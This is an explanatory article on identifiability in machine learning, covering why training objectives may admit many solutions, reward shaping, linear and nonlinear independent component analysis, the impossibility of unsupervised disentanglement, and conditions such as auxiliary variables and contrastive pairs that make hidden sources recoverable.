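# Identifiability: When a Training Objective Determines the Function a Model Learns

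## When does an objective determine a function?

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data, together with the assumptions of the model, would leave only one possible value for it. In machine learning, the quantity is often a whole function. Designers choose a training objective, usually a loss to minimise, and hope that the function with the lowest loss is the one they had in mind. Sometimes many functions share the lowest loss. Which of them a model learns then depends on other things, such as the architecture, the starting weights or the optimiser.

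### An example with two answers

Suppose two examiners mark the same large pile of essays, one on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 10, and somebody loses the names. This leaves two unmatched lists of marks, each spread evenly over its scale. Let X be the first examiner's marks, uniform on [0,1], and Y the second's, uniform on [0,10]. We want a continuous, invertible function that converts the first examiner's marks into the second's, but we can only test whether the converted marks have the same distribution as Y.

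A continuous invertible function on an interval is either always increasing or always decreasing. If g is increasing, it must map the lowest tenth of the x-marks to the lowest tenth of the y-marks, the lowest half to the lowest half, and so on for every fraction, so g(x) = 10x. If g is decreasing, it must map the lowest tenth to the highest tenth, and so on, so g(x) = 10 − 10x. The decreasing function would be correct if the second examiner had been counting faults.

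One essay with known marks on both scales is enough to determine the function, unless its mark is exactly at the midpoint. If the essay that got 0.2 also got 2, the function is 10x; if it got 8, the function is 10 − 10x. An input with its correct output is called an anchor pair. An anchor pair at the midpoint is useless because both functions map 0.5 to 5. Pairs close to the midpoint are nearly as useless in practice, since 0.49 maps to either 4.9 or 5.1 and a little noise hides the difference.

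The same reasoning applies to any two distributions with positive density on an interval. The two solutions are H⁻¹(F(x)) and H⁻¹(1 − F(x)), where F is the cumulative distribution function of X (the share of marks at or below x) and H is that of Y. They are equal only at the median of X. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, prove this for differentiable functions by first turning each distribution into a uniform one. Any stretching would lower the density, so a differentiable map that keeps a uniform distribution uniform must have slope 1 or −1 everywhere, which leaves only u and 1 − u.

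Without the continuity requirement, even an interval has infinitely many solutions, as Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) point out in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, a study of one method for translating between unpaired image collections. For example, a function that swaps the marks between 0.1 and 0.2 with those between 0.6 and 0.7, then multiplies by ten, still matches the distribution.

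In two or more dimensions, continuity no longer helps determine the function. Suppose each essay gets one mark for style and one for argument, and the pairs of marks fill a square evenly. We can draw a circle anywhere inside the square and rotate each point in it about the centre by an angle that depends only on the point's distance from the centre and falls to zero at the rim. This stirring is continuous and reversible, and it preserves area, so the points stay evenly spread. Every circle and every amount of stirring yields another solution. Anchor pairs alone don't determine the function either, because for any finite number of them, some circle contains none of them.

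### Definitions

The *intended mapping* is the function the designers want the model to learn, here 10x. The *solution set* is the set of all functions that achieve the best possible value of the objective, given unlimited data. The intended mapping is *identifiable* if it is the only function in the solution set. *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) adds the usual proviso "almost everywhere", which means that two functions count as the same if they differ only on inputs of total probability zero. A function in the solution set that differs from the intended mapping in a way that matters is a *spurious solution*.

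Exact uniqueness is rare, and most theorems establish something weaker. An *indeterminacy* is the set of changes one can make to a solution without making the objective worse, and a function is identifiable *up to* an indeterminacy if all solutions differ from it only by those changes. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) reserves the term strong identifiability for exact uniqueness; some authors call the weaker case partial or set identifiability. The value of a weaker result depends on its indeterminacy. A function identified up to a change of scale is almost fully determined. By contrast, plain nonlinear ICA, which tries to recover independent hidden sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture of them, has infinitely many solutions with no simple relation to one another (Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues, 2021, *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data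 with Structured Nonlinear ICA*).

Three more terms describe the examiners' problem in general. If x has distribution P, the *push-forward* of P through g, written g#P, is the distribution of g(x). It gives a set A the probability under P that g(x) falls in A. *Distribution matching* is the search for a g whose push-forward equals the target distribution. A *measure-preserving automorphism*, or MPA, is an invertible map m from a space to itself that leaves the distribution unchanged, so that m#P = P. The flip u → 1 − u and the stirring of the square are both MPAs of uniform distributions. For a Gaussian with mean μ, Shrestha and Fu give the reflection x → 2μ − x. For a spherical Gaussian in several dimensions, every rotation about its mean is an MPA.

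Given one invertible solution, the MPAs generate all the others. If g matches the distributions, then applying an MPA m followed by g also matches them, because m leaves the input distribution unchanged. Conversely, if two invertible functions g and g′ both match the distributions, then applying g′ followed by the inverse of g is an MPA. The number of invertible solutions therefore equals the number of MPAs, including the identity, which is two for smooth maps of the interval and infinite for the square. Shrestha and Fu also prove that any continuous, everywhere positive density on a domain without holes has at least one MPA besides the identity, so the problem is not specific to symmetric densities like the Gaussian.

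### Four levels of ambiguity

Two trained models can differ while their losses agree, and the difference can sit at four levels.

*Weight ambiguity* means that different weights produce the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with all their connections, doesn't change any output. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) call this parameter non-identifiability in *Position*, a paper on what test loss doesn't determine about language models. It doesn't affect the model's predictions, but they argue that it can matter in further training.

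*Representation ambiguity* occurs when models produce the same outputs with different internal representations. The classic example is factor analysis, which explains observations as a linear function of a few hidden Gaussian factors plus noise. Rotating the factors, with a matching adjustment to the matrix that turns them into observations, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. A psychologist who names the first factor "verbal ability" has therefore named one of infinitely many directions that fit equally well. The weights change here too, but so do the hidden factors that the psychologist is interpreting.

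*On-data ambiguity* occurs when functions that differ on the training inputs have equal loss, as with 10x and 10 − 10x. It is typical of objectives that score outputs collectively. By contrast, if every training input came with its correct output and the loss were the squared error, a function that was wrong on any appreciable share of inputs would have a higher loss than the correct one.

Functions that give the correct output for every training input can still differ on other inputs. This is called *off-data ambiguity*. Reizinger and colleagues trained a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on strings in which every a comes before every b and the two letters appear equally often. They then gave it prompts such as "abaa", which break the ordering rule and so have probability zero in training, and checked whether the completions still evened out the counts. They did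 in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, against none for an untrained network. Two further models, one given extra training to encourage this behaviour and the other to discourage it, reached the same minimal test loss but completed the prompts very differently. The loss therefore cannot explain the 43.7%. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learning method prefer some solutions to others that fit equally well. The percentage is specific to this toy grammar, but the argument holds wherever some inputs have probability zero.

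If every string of real text has some nonzero probability, exact ties disappear. Reizinger and colleagues accept this assumption and study near-ties. They take a distribution that has in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They show that for any margin, however small, and any sufficiently long prompt, another distribution lies within that margin of the first and gives the wrong answer. They measure the margin by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the gap in expected log loss. The proof covers one simplified model of text and shows only that such a distribution exists, not that training would find it.

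### Other routes to the wrong function

A model can end up with the wrong function for reasons that have nothing to do with identifiability, and the remedies are different.

The simplest reason a model may learn the wrong function is too little data. With twenty marks from each examiner, the best-fitting conversion might be 9.6x instead of 10x. A few thousand more marks would shrink that error, but no number of unpaired marks can distinguish 10x from 10 − 10x. This is why the definitions assume unlimited data.

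Optimisation can also fail. Training might stall at a function that gives every essay a 5. The loss would then be well above its minimum, so the engineers could see that something was wrong. They could not detect a spurious solution this way, because its loss is zero. Shrestha and Fu stress that identifiability describes the set of zero-loss solutions, not the procedure that searches for one.

An objective whose optimum excludes the intended mapping is worse than either. Suppose low marks from the second examiner were more likely to survive, so that the surviving list is distributed like 10U², with U uniform on [0,1]. The functions that match are then 10x² and 10(1 − x)². The correct conversion, 10x, has a higher loss than both, and more data of the same kind only makes that difference clearer. An anchor pair would at least reveal the problem. An essay marked 0.3 by the first examiner and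 3 by the second fits neither solution, since they convert 0.3 to 0.9 and 4.9.

Real projects tend to have several of these problems at once. Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single anchor pair is enough, given an assumption about the structure of the mapping, but they used ten to translate outlines of shoes into rotated pictures of shoes. They attribute the gap to assumptions that hold only approximately and to a training problem that nobody can solve exactly.

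### When an ambiguity does no harm

Some ambiguities are not worth removing because they do not affect the task the model is used for. Xi and Bloem-Reddy propose calling a task identifiable if every member of the solution set gives the same result on it, even if the model itself is not identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply the same test to reward functions and use the term "ambiguity tolerance" for the ambiguity an application can accept.

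In reinforcement learning an agent moves between states, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to each move from state s to state s′ by action a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy earns the highest expected total, where each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. Now pick any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state (zero for states where the episode ends), and change the reward to

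R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. When these are summed, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a converse, that without more knowledge of the environment, no other change except rescaling the reward by a positive constant is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

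Which shaped version a learning algorithm returns therefore doesn't matter to someone who wants a good policy, but it matters a great deal to someone who reads the reward to find out what the designers value. Suppose a grid has a reward of 1 on one goal square and 0 everywhere else, Φ is the distance to the goal, and γ is 0.9. The shaped reward for a step from distance 5 to distance 4 is 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4, while the reward for a step back to distance 6 is 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 0.4. The immediate reward is therefore higher for moving away from the goal. The best policy still heads for the goal, because an agent that retreats and stays at distance 6 receives −0.6 on every later step. Its discounted total is −5, the same as the total shaping term for an agent that walks straight to the goal, but the second agent also receives the reward of 1 at the goal.

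Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, encountered this problem on similar grids and searched among the shaped versions of a reward for the simplest one. With hand-made rewards, the search recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons stayed noisy, which suggests that they contained real errors as well as harmless shaping. They also warn that although shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it can make that policy easier or harder to find.

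How much ambiguity remains depends on the data. Skalse and colleagues show that demonstrations by an expert who usually, but not always, picks the better action do not rule out potential shaping. Comparisons between arbitrary fragments of behaviour do rule it out, given unlimited comparisons and the right model of human error. A fragment can begin in any state, so the leftover −Φ(s₀) is no longer the same for every fragment.

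The same demonstrations also fail to rule out a kind of change to the reward function that can alter the best policy in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either state, and another gives 100 for A and −98 for B. Both average 1, so the best policy is the same under both. If the agent moves to an environment where the action always leads to B, the first reward function still gives 1, but the second gives −98. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward function that fits the original data perfectly can have any expected value. Potential shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged in the new environment, because its terms cancel whatever the transition probabilities are.

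## Why can unlabelled data not reveal its hidden sources?

The examiners in the earlier example left marks on both scales, but in many problems people have only recordings and have never observed the signals behind them. *Independent Component Analysis*, a tutorial by Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), gives the standard example. Two people talk at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the separate voices from the recordings.

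Independent component analysis (ICA) models observed data as x = f(s), where x is the list of observed values, s is the list of hidden sources, and f is an unknown invertible *mixing function*. It assumes that the sources are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others. It then searches for an unmixing function g that makes the components of g(x) independent too. Whether those components are the original sources depends on which functions are allowed for f and g.

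### Linear mixtures

Suppose first that the mixing is linear, so x = As for some invertible matrix A. Multiplying a source by a nonzero constant and dividing the matching column of A by the same constant leaves x unchanged, so the data cannot determine a source's scale or sign. The order of the sources is also arbitrary. These ambiguities matter little, since a voice played back louder, or listed second instead of first, is still the same voice. By convention, each source has mean zero and variance 1.

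Most methods begin by *whitening* the recordings, which means applying a linear transformation that makes them uncorrelated, each with variance 1. This is always possible, but any rotation of whitened data is also white, so with two sources, one angle remains unknown. The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) illustrates this with two uniform sources, whose joint values fill a square. Linear mixing turns the square into a parallelogram, and whitening turns that into a tilted square. Rotating the tilted square until its sides are parallel to the axes recovers the sources.

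Most distributions have no edges to line up, so practical methods rely on the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves. Excess kurtosis, which depends on how heavy a distribution's tails are, is one measure of this distance. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. For two uniform sources, the combination cos θ · s₁ + sin θ · s₂ has excess kurtosis −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This equals −1.2 when the combination is a single source and −0.6 when it is an equal mixture of both. An algorithm can therefore try different angles and keep the one where the excess kurtosis is farthest from zero.

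A short proof by Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, makes clear exactly when the angle is recoverable. With two sources it goes as follows. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the sources' densities, and suppose that rotating the sources by an angle θ gives two variables y₁ and y₂ that are also independent. The log density of independent variables is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so differentiating it once by y₁ and once by y₂ must give zero. Writing the same derivative in terms of the sources gives

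sin θ cos θ [ℓ₁″(s₁) − ℓ₂″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

If sin θ cos θ = 0, the rotation is a multiple of 90 degrees and only swaps the sources or flips their signs. Otherwise the bracket must be zero everywhere. Since s₁ and s₂ can vary separately, this requires both second derivatives to equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, which makes the source Gaussian. So the angle is recoverable unless both sources are Gaussian.

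For any number of sources, the condition is that at most one is Gaussian. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) credits this form of the theorem to Comon (1994), although Darmois and Skitovich had proved the underlying result in the 1950s. The short proof needs smooth densities, so it excludes uniform sources, but the older theorem covers them.

Multiple Gaussian sources are unidentifiable for the same reason as the psychologist's factors in factor analysis. Two independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1 have joint density exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)/2π, which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotation leaves it unchanged. Hyvärinen and colleagues note in their textbook that if a mixture contains both Gaussian and non-Gaussian sources, the non-Gaussian ones can still be recovered, but multiple Gaussian ones come out as arbitrary mixtures of one another.

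### The Darmois construction

Many real mixtures are not linear. The brightness of a pixel, for example, is a complicated function of where the objects and lamps are. Suppose f can be any smooth invertible function. This adds at least one ambiguity, because if s₁ and s₂ are independent, so are s₁³ and s₂, or any other functions of each source alone. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, therefore count the sources as recovered if each one is correct up to its position in the list and an invertible function applied to it alone. Each recovered source then depends on only one true source, just as a thermometer with an unfamiliar scale still measures only temperature.

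Even this weaker goal is out of reach. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, and in a journal paper the following year, showed that if there is no limit on the mixing function, the problem always has infinitely many solutions. Many of these mix the sources together. Their method extends a construction that the statistician Georges Darmois published in 1952, which turns any observed variables with a joint density into independent ones:

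1. Replace x₁ by its rank, u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), which is the share of all observations with a first value at or below x₁. Ranks are uniform on [0,1].
2. Among only those observations whose first value is exactly x₁, rank the second value: u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).
3. If there is a third variable, rank it among the observations that share both x₁ and x₂, and continue in the same way.

Among observations with the same x₁, the rank u₂ is uniform on [0,1]. x₁ therefore gives no information about u₂, so u₁ and u₂ are independent. The steps are also reversible, since u₁ determines x₁, and x₁ and u₂ together determine x₂. The ranks thus meet all of ICA's requirements for sources.

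A small example shows how far they can be from the true ones. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform on [0,1], and let two instruments record their sum, x₁ = s₁ + s₂, and their difference, x₂ = s₁ − s₂. Consider only cases where the sum is at most 1 (the other half of the square works similarly). The points with a smaller sum than x₁ form a triangle of area x₁²/2. Among points with the same sum, s₁ is uniform between 0 and x₁, and ranking by the difference is the same as ranking by s₁. The construction therefore gives

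u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2 and u₂ = s₁/(s₁ + s₂).

So u₁ depends on the total and u₂ is the first source's share of the total. Sources of 0.2 and 0.6 give u₁ = 0.32 and u₂ = 0.25. If the first source rises to 0.3 and the second stays the same, u₁ becomes about 0.41 and u₂ about 0.33, so both components change although only one source did. The mixture in this example is linear, and linear ICA would separate it. The sources are unrecoverable only because we allow nonlinear unmixing functions.

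Since u₁ is x₁ on a different scale, the construction treats the first instrument's recording as a source. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call this an "absurd case", in which any observed variable could be taken for an independent component. Numbering the instruments in reverse order gives another solution. So does first applying any of infinitely many invertible transformations to the recordings.

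Gresele and colleagues point out that the construction also produces independent components from data whose true sources were dependent. Finding independent components is therefore not evidence that independent sources produced the data.

Assuming non-Gaussian sources solved the linear problem, but it doesn't help here. We can give a uniform variable any continuous distribution by applying the inverse of that distribution's cumulative distribution function. So even if an engineer knew the exact distribution of each voice and transformed u₁ and u₂ to match, the results would still be mixtures of the two voices.

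The textbook by Hyvärinen and colleagues describes a result by Lin that helps explain the difference between linear and nonlinear mixing. Near any single point, a smooth mixing function is approximately linear, and the density around that point determines only part of the local matrix. With two sources, one degree of freedom remains, like the unknown angle after whitening. If the mixing is linear, the matrix is the same everywhere, so the density at a second point can supply the missing information, but if it is nonlinear, the matrix changes from point to point, and each new point adds another unknown.

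### Rotating uniform sources

Unlike the Darmois construction, which starts from the observations, a second construction starts from the true sources and mixes them with a measure-preserving automorphism (MPA). Gresele and colleagues call this the "rotated-Gaussian" MPA. It uses the fact that rotating a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged, and extends this to non-Gaussian sources.

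Let s₁ and s₂ again be independent and uniform on [0,1], and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The construction has three steps:

1. Convert each source to a Gaussian, z₁ = Φ⁻¹(s₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(s₂).
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which gives (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2.
3. Convert each result back to a uniform variable by applying Φ.

Take the point (0.9, 0.5). A standard Gaussian is below 1.28 with probability 0.9 and below 0 with probability 0.5, so the point becomes (1.28, 0). Rotation moves it to (0.91, 0.91). Since a standard Gaussian is below 0.91 with probability 0.82, the final point is (0.82, 0.82). The same steps for other points give:

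| Sources | As Gaussians | After rotation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

Raising the first source from 0.5 to 0.9 raises both new coordinates. Raising the second source instead lowers the first coordinate and raises the second, so each new coordinate mixes both sources. Yet the new coordinates are exactly uniform. They are also exactly independent, because rotating two independent standard Gaussians gives two independent standard Gaussians, and the last step changes each one separately.

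Like any MPA, this scrambling gives a second solution. A model that takes the new coordinates as its sources, undoes the scrambling and then applies f produces the same distribution of x as the original model.

Rotating the square directly would not have worked, because its corners would have ended up outside the original square, which is how linear ICA detects a wrong angle. Converting to Gaussians removes the corners before the rotation, and converting back restores them. Every angle therefore gives a solution, but only multiples of 90 degrees keep the sources separate.

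### The impossibility theorem for disentangled representations

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to learn *disentangled* representations. They assumed that a few factors, such as an object's position, size and colour, generate each image. A disentangled representation has a separate coordinate for each factor, so changing one factor should change only one coordinate. For several years researchers tried to learn such representations without labels by training networks to produce independent coordinates.

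Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this objective is not enough. For two or more independent factors z with a joint density, they showed that infinitely many invertible functions leave the distribution of z unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. The proof uses the Gaussian construction above, but replaces the 45-degree rotation with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries.

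Suppose a method finds a representation with one coordinate for each factor in z. Replacing z with its scrambled version gives another generative model with the same distribution of images, but the representation is completely entangled with respect to that model's factors. A method that uses only images cannot distinguish the two models, so it must fail for at least one of them.

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, that they have a density (which excludes a purely categorical factor, such as the type of object), and that the learner sees only individual images, with no labels. To conclude that learning is impossible, we must also assume that the process turning factors into images could be anything. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one.

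### How much the method mattered in practice

They also tested the leading methods of the time, all variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder network that compresses each image into a code of a few numbers, with some noise, and a decoder network that reconstructs the image from the code. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes the codes towards a prior distribution, usually independent standard Gaussians. The variants change this penalty to make the numbers in the code more independent, in the hope that they will match the true factors more closely. Hyvärinen and colleagues note in their review that the Gaussian prior makes the ambiguity worse, because even rotating the codes leaves the prior unchanged.

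Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and optimiser. The models covered every combination of six methods, six penalty strengths and seven sets of images with known factors, with 50 random seeds for each combination. The researchers then used the known factors to score how well each model had separated them, on six measures.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%, slightly more than the method did. In many cases, a lucky run at a bad penalty strength scored higher than an unlucky run at a good one. These percentages depend on which penalty strengths the researchers chose, and they acknowledge that some methods might have done better at other strengths. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled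 Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) later extended the study to eight data sets and more than 14,000 models, and reached the same conclusions.

Variation between seeds would matter less if engineers could recognise the good runs without labels. However, the obvious signals, including the reconstruction error and the VAE's training objective, had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. The original study also used labels to choose a method and penalty strength on one data set, then applied that choice to another. When the measure of disentanglement stayed the same, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3% of trials. This fell to 54.9% when the measure changed too. The figure was 80.7% when only the seed changed.

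This would be expected if many different representations satisfied the objective about equally well, but the experiment cannot establish that this was the cause. Some runs may have stopped at poor solutions, and the objectives did not always produce the independence they were designed for. For most of the methods, a stronger penalty made the components of the noisy codes used in training less correlated with each other, but made the components of the average codes, which researchers normally use as the representation, more correlated.

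It is also unclear how much the entanglement mattered for later use. The researchers trained classifiers to recover the factors from each representation, and compared their accuracy after 100 and 10,000 labelled examples. Classifiers did not reliably need fewer examples when the representation had a higher disentanglement score. The researchers advise caution about this result because few of the models were well disentangled. They did not test other possible benefits of disentanglement, such as interpretability.

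### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues rules out learning disentangled representations only for a learner without inductive biases, one that treats every way of generating images as equally plausible. They do not conclude that it is impossible in practice, but argue that a successful method needs a bias that selects some solutions over others, and data for which the selected solutions are the right ones. For example, a network that favours simple decoders might settle on the same representation every time, but this would be the true one only if the process that generated the images was simple in the same way.

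*Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* (2022) replies instead that two sets of factors can have the same distribution but different likelihoods, where the likelihood is the probability of an image given the factors. The rotated sources are an example, since the same factor values produce different images in the two models. However, someone who has only the images doesn't know the true likelihood, so they can use this difference only with some prior knowledge of how factors produce images.

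In 2019, Hyvärinen and colleagues proved that the sources can be recovered, each up to its own invertible function, if an observed auxiliary variable such as a time index changes their distributions in enough different ways. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) gives similar guarantees without an auxiliary variable by restricting which sources affect which observations.

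*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that independent factors are identifiable if small changes in different factors always move the observation in perpendicular directions. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which applies when the mixing function is unrestricted, because the perpendicularity condition excludes most mixing functions. The paper nonetheless presents its result as a direct challenge to the theorem.

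## What makes the hidden sources recoverable?

Independence alone can't identify the true sources, so a method for recovering them needs more informative data or stronger assumptions about the mixing. A theorem by Xi and Bloem-Reddy shows what each can contribute. If two models produce the same distribution of observations, some invertible map A turns the first model's sources into the second's. A must turn one permitted source distribution into another, and applying the inverse of A before the first model's mixing function must give another permitted mixing function. The indeterminacies of a model are exactly the maps that meet both conditions.

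In linear ICA, rotating the sources by 45 degrees keeps the mixing linear, so it meets the condition on functions, but it generally makes the sources dependent unless they are Gaussian. In nonlinear ICA with no restriction on the mixing, the condition on functions excludes almost nothing, and the known ways of scrambling the sources also meet the condition on distributions. Researchers have therefore tried to tighten one condition or the other.

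### Extra observations

A map that mixes independent sources into outputs that are also independent works for one particular source distribution. Take two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 and rotate them by 45 degrees, so that y₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Then y₁ and y₂ are also independent. Suppose that later in the recording the first speaker talks louder, so s₁ has variance 4 while s₂ still has variance 1. The covariance of y₁ and y₂ becomes (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, and the later part of the recording rules out the rotation.

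Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, uses changes in the sources' distributions over time. It cuts a recording into segments and trains a neural network to predict which segment each data point came from. To do this well, the network has to represent how the segments' distributions differ. If the sources are independent within each segment, those differences are a sum of contributions from each source. With unlimited data, the network's last hidden layer then contains a linear mixture of fixed functions, one of each source. If only the loudness changes, each function is the square of its source, so the source's sign can't be recovered.

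Hyvärinen and colleagues generalised the idea in 2019. They replace the segment number with any observed *auxiliary variable* u that shifts the distribution of the sources. It could be the time, the previous data point, a class label, the sound that accompanies an image or the stimulus in a brain-imaging experiment. The sources must be independent once u is known, so that their log density is a sum:

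log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + … + qₙ(sₙ, u).

The hidden sources need not be independent overall. For example, two factories' noise levels may rise and fall together over a day because both have the same working hours, but still be independent at any given hour.

The auxiliary variable must also add information that x does not contain. If an engineer used the first recording, x₁ = s₁ + s₂, as u, fixing u would make s₁ equal to u − s₂, so the sources would be completely dependent.

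Training uses two sets of pairs. One contains the real pairs (x, u), and in the other each x has a u taken at random from another data point. A network learns to tell them apart, and its output must have the form

ψ₁(h₁(x), u) + … + ψₙ(hₙ(x), u),

where h₁ to hₙ are learned features and the ψ functions are learned too. With unlimited data, the best possible output is log p(x | u) − log p(x). The mixing function stretches both densities by the same factor, which cancels, and this leaves log p(s | u) − log p(s). The network's output therefore depends on the densities of the sources, although the network never receives the sources themselves.

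### Why many shifts rule out a common spurious map

The proof uses the same mixed derivative as the proof for linear mixtures. With two sources, let y₁ and y₂ be the learned features, and write the true sources as functions of them, v₁(y₁, y₂) and v₂(y₁, y₂). The best output satisfies

ψ₁(y₁, u) + ψ₂(y₂, u) = q₁(v₁, u) + q₂(v₂, u) − log p(v₁, v₂).

Differentiating by y₁ and then by y₂ turns the left side into zero. With q′ and q″ for the derivatives of q with respect to the source, the result is

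a₁q₁″ + a₂q₂″ + b₁q₁′ + b₂q₂′ = c.

Here aᵢ is the product of vᵢ's derivatives with respect to y₁ and y₂, bᵢ is the mixed derivative of vᵢ, and c comes from the term log p(v₁, v₂). At any given point, the a's, b's and c are the same for every u, and only the q's change.

A single value of u gives one equation for all these unknowns, and many scrambled solutions satisfy it. With five values, subtracting the first equation from the other four removes c and leaves four equations for a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, each with zero on the right. If these are linearly independent, all four unknowns must be zero. Since a₁ = 0, the first source varies with only one of the features at that point, and the same is true of the second source. The map is smooth and invertible, so the pairing cannot switch from one point to another, and each feature is an invertible function of a single source.

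The theorem requires 2n + 1 values of u for n sources, so ten sources require 21. The resulting equations must also be linearly independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this requirement the *assumption of variability* and say it is the only assumption that isn't weak or natural.

The assumption can fail however many values u takes. For example, if the sources are Gaussian with mean zero and only their variances change, q′ and q″ always change in the same proportion for each source, so each contributes one independent quantity instead of two. For such simple families, Hyvärinen and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which only a linear mixture of functions of the sources is recovered, as in time-contrastive learning. They suggest using linear ICA to separate this mixture.

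### Identifiable autoencoders

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) showed that this linear mixing is often avoidable. Its identifiable VAE, or iVAE, replaces the usual fixed prior with one that depends on u. The model also allows for noise and for more observed variables than sources. Each source's distribution comes from an exponential family with k parameters that depend on u, so k = 2 for a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change with u.

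With nk + 1 suitable values of u, the model determines the sources' sufficient statistics (such as s and s² for a Gaussian) up to an invertible linear map. Under some smoothness conditions, it also determines the sources themselves, up to their order and a separate function applied to each, if k is at least 2, or if k is 1 and the statistic is not monotonic, as with s² when only the variance changes.

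One exception is a set of Gaussian sources whose means shift between segments while their variances stay fixed and equal. Rotating the sources also rotates their means, but the rotated sources are still independent Gaussians with the same variances in every segment, so the rotation can't be detected however many segments there are.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on five artificial sources in 40 segments of 1,000 points each. The average correlation between the true and recovered sources was above 95%, while three kinds of VAE without the auxiliary variable failed to recover them. In another test, one observed variable was enough to tell the segments apart, so time-contrastive learning classified them accurately without unmixing the sources. The iVAE, which has to model all the data, still recovered the sources.

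In the published version of the paper, the researchers also claimed that the result holds for discrete observations. They later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, though their experiments suggest that something similar may be true.

### Contrastive learning from pairs

Common methods for learning image representations have no explicit auxiliary variable, but a second view of the same image can serve a similar purpose. In contrastive learning, an encoder learns to give similar codes to two altered versions of an image, called a positive pair, and dissimilar codes to unrelated images. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that under certain assumptions the encoder recovers the factors behind the images up to a rotation or reflection.

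They assume that the factors z are spread uniformly over a sphere and that the factors z̃ of the second view cluster around them with density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). The proof has three steps:

1. With unlimited unrelated images for comparison, the loss measures how badly the clustering of the codes matches the clustering of the true factors.
2. At the minimum the two match, so the dot product of any two codes equals the dot product of the true factors, up to a constant.
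3. Only rotations and reflections, possibly with a change of scale, preserve all dot products.

The rotation remains because the assumed clustering is the same in every direction. Zimmermann and colleagues remove it for factors that fill a convex region, such as a box, if the clustering depends on a distance that rotation changes. One such distance is the sum of absolute differences, which is 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 0) but about 1.41 after a 45-degree rotation. Under these conditions, the encoder recovers each factor separately, up to order, sign and scale. The loss must use the same distance as the true process, so an engineer needs to know something about how the pairs are generated.

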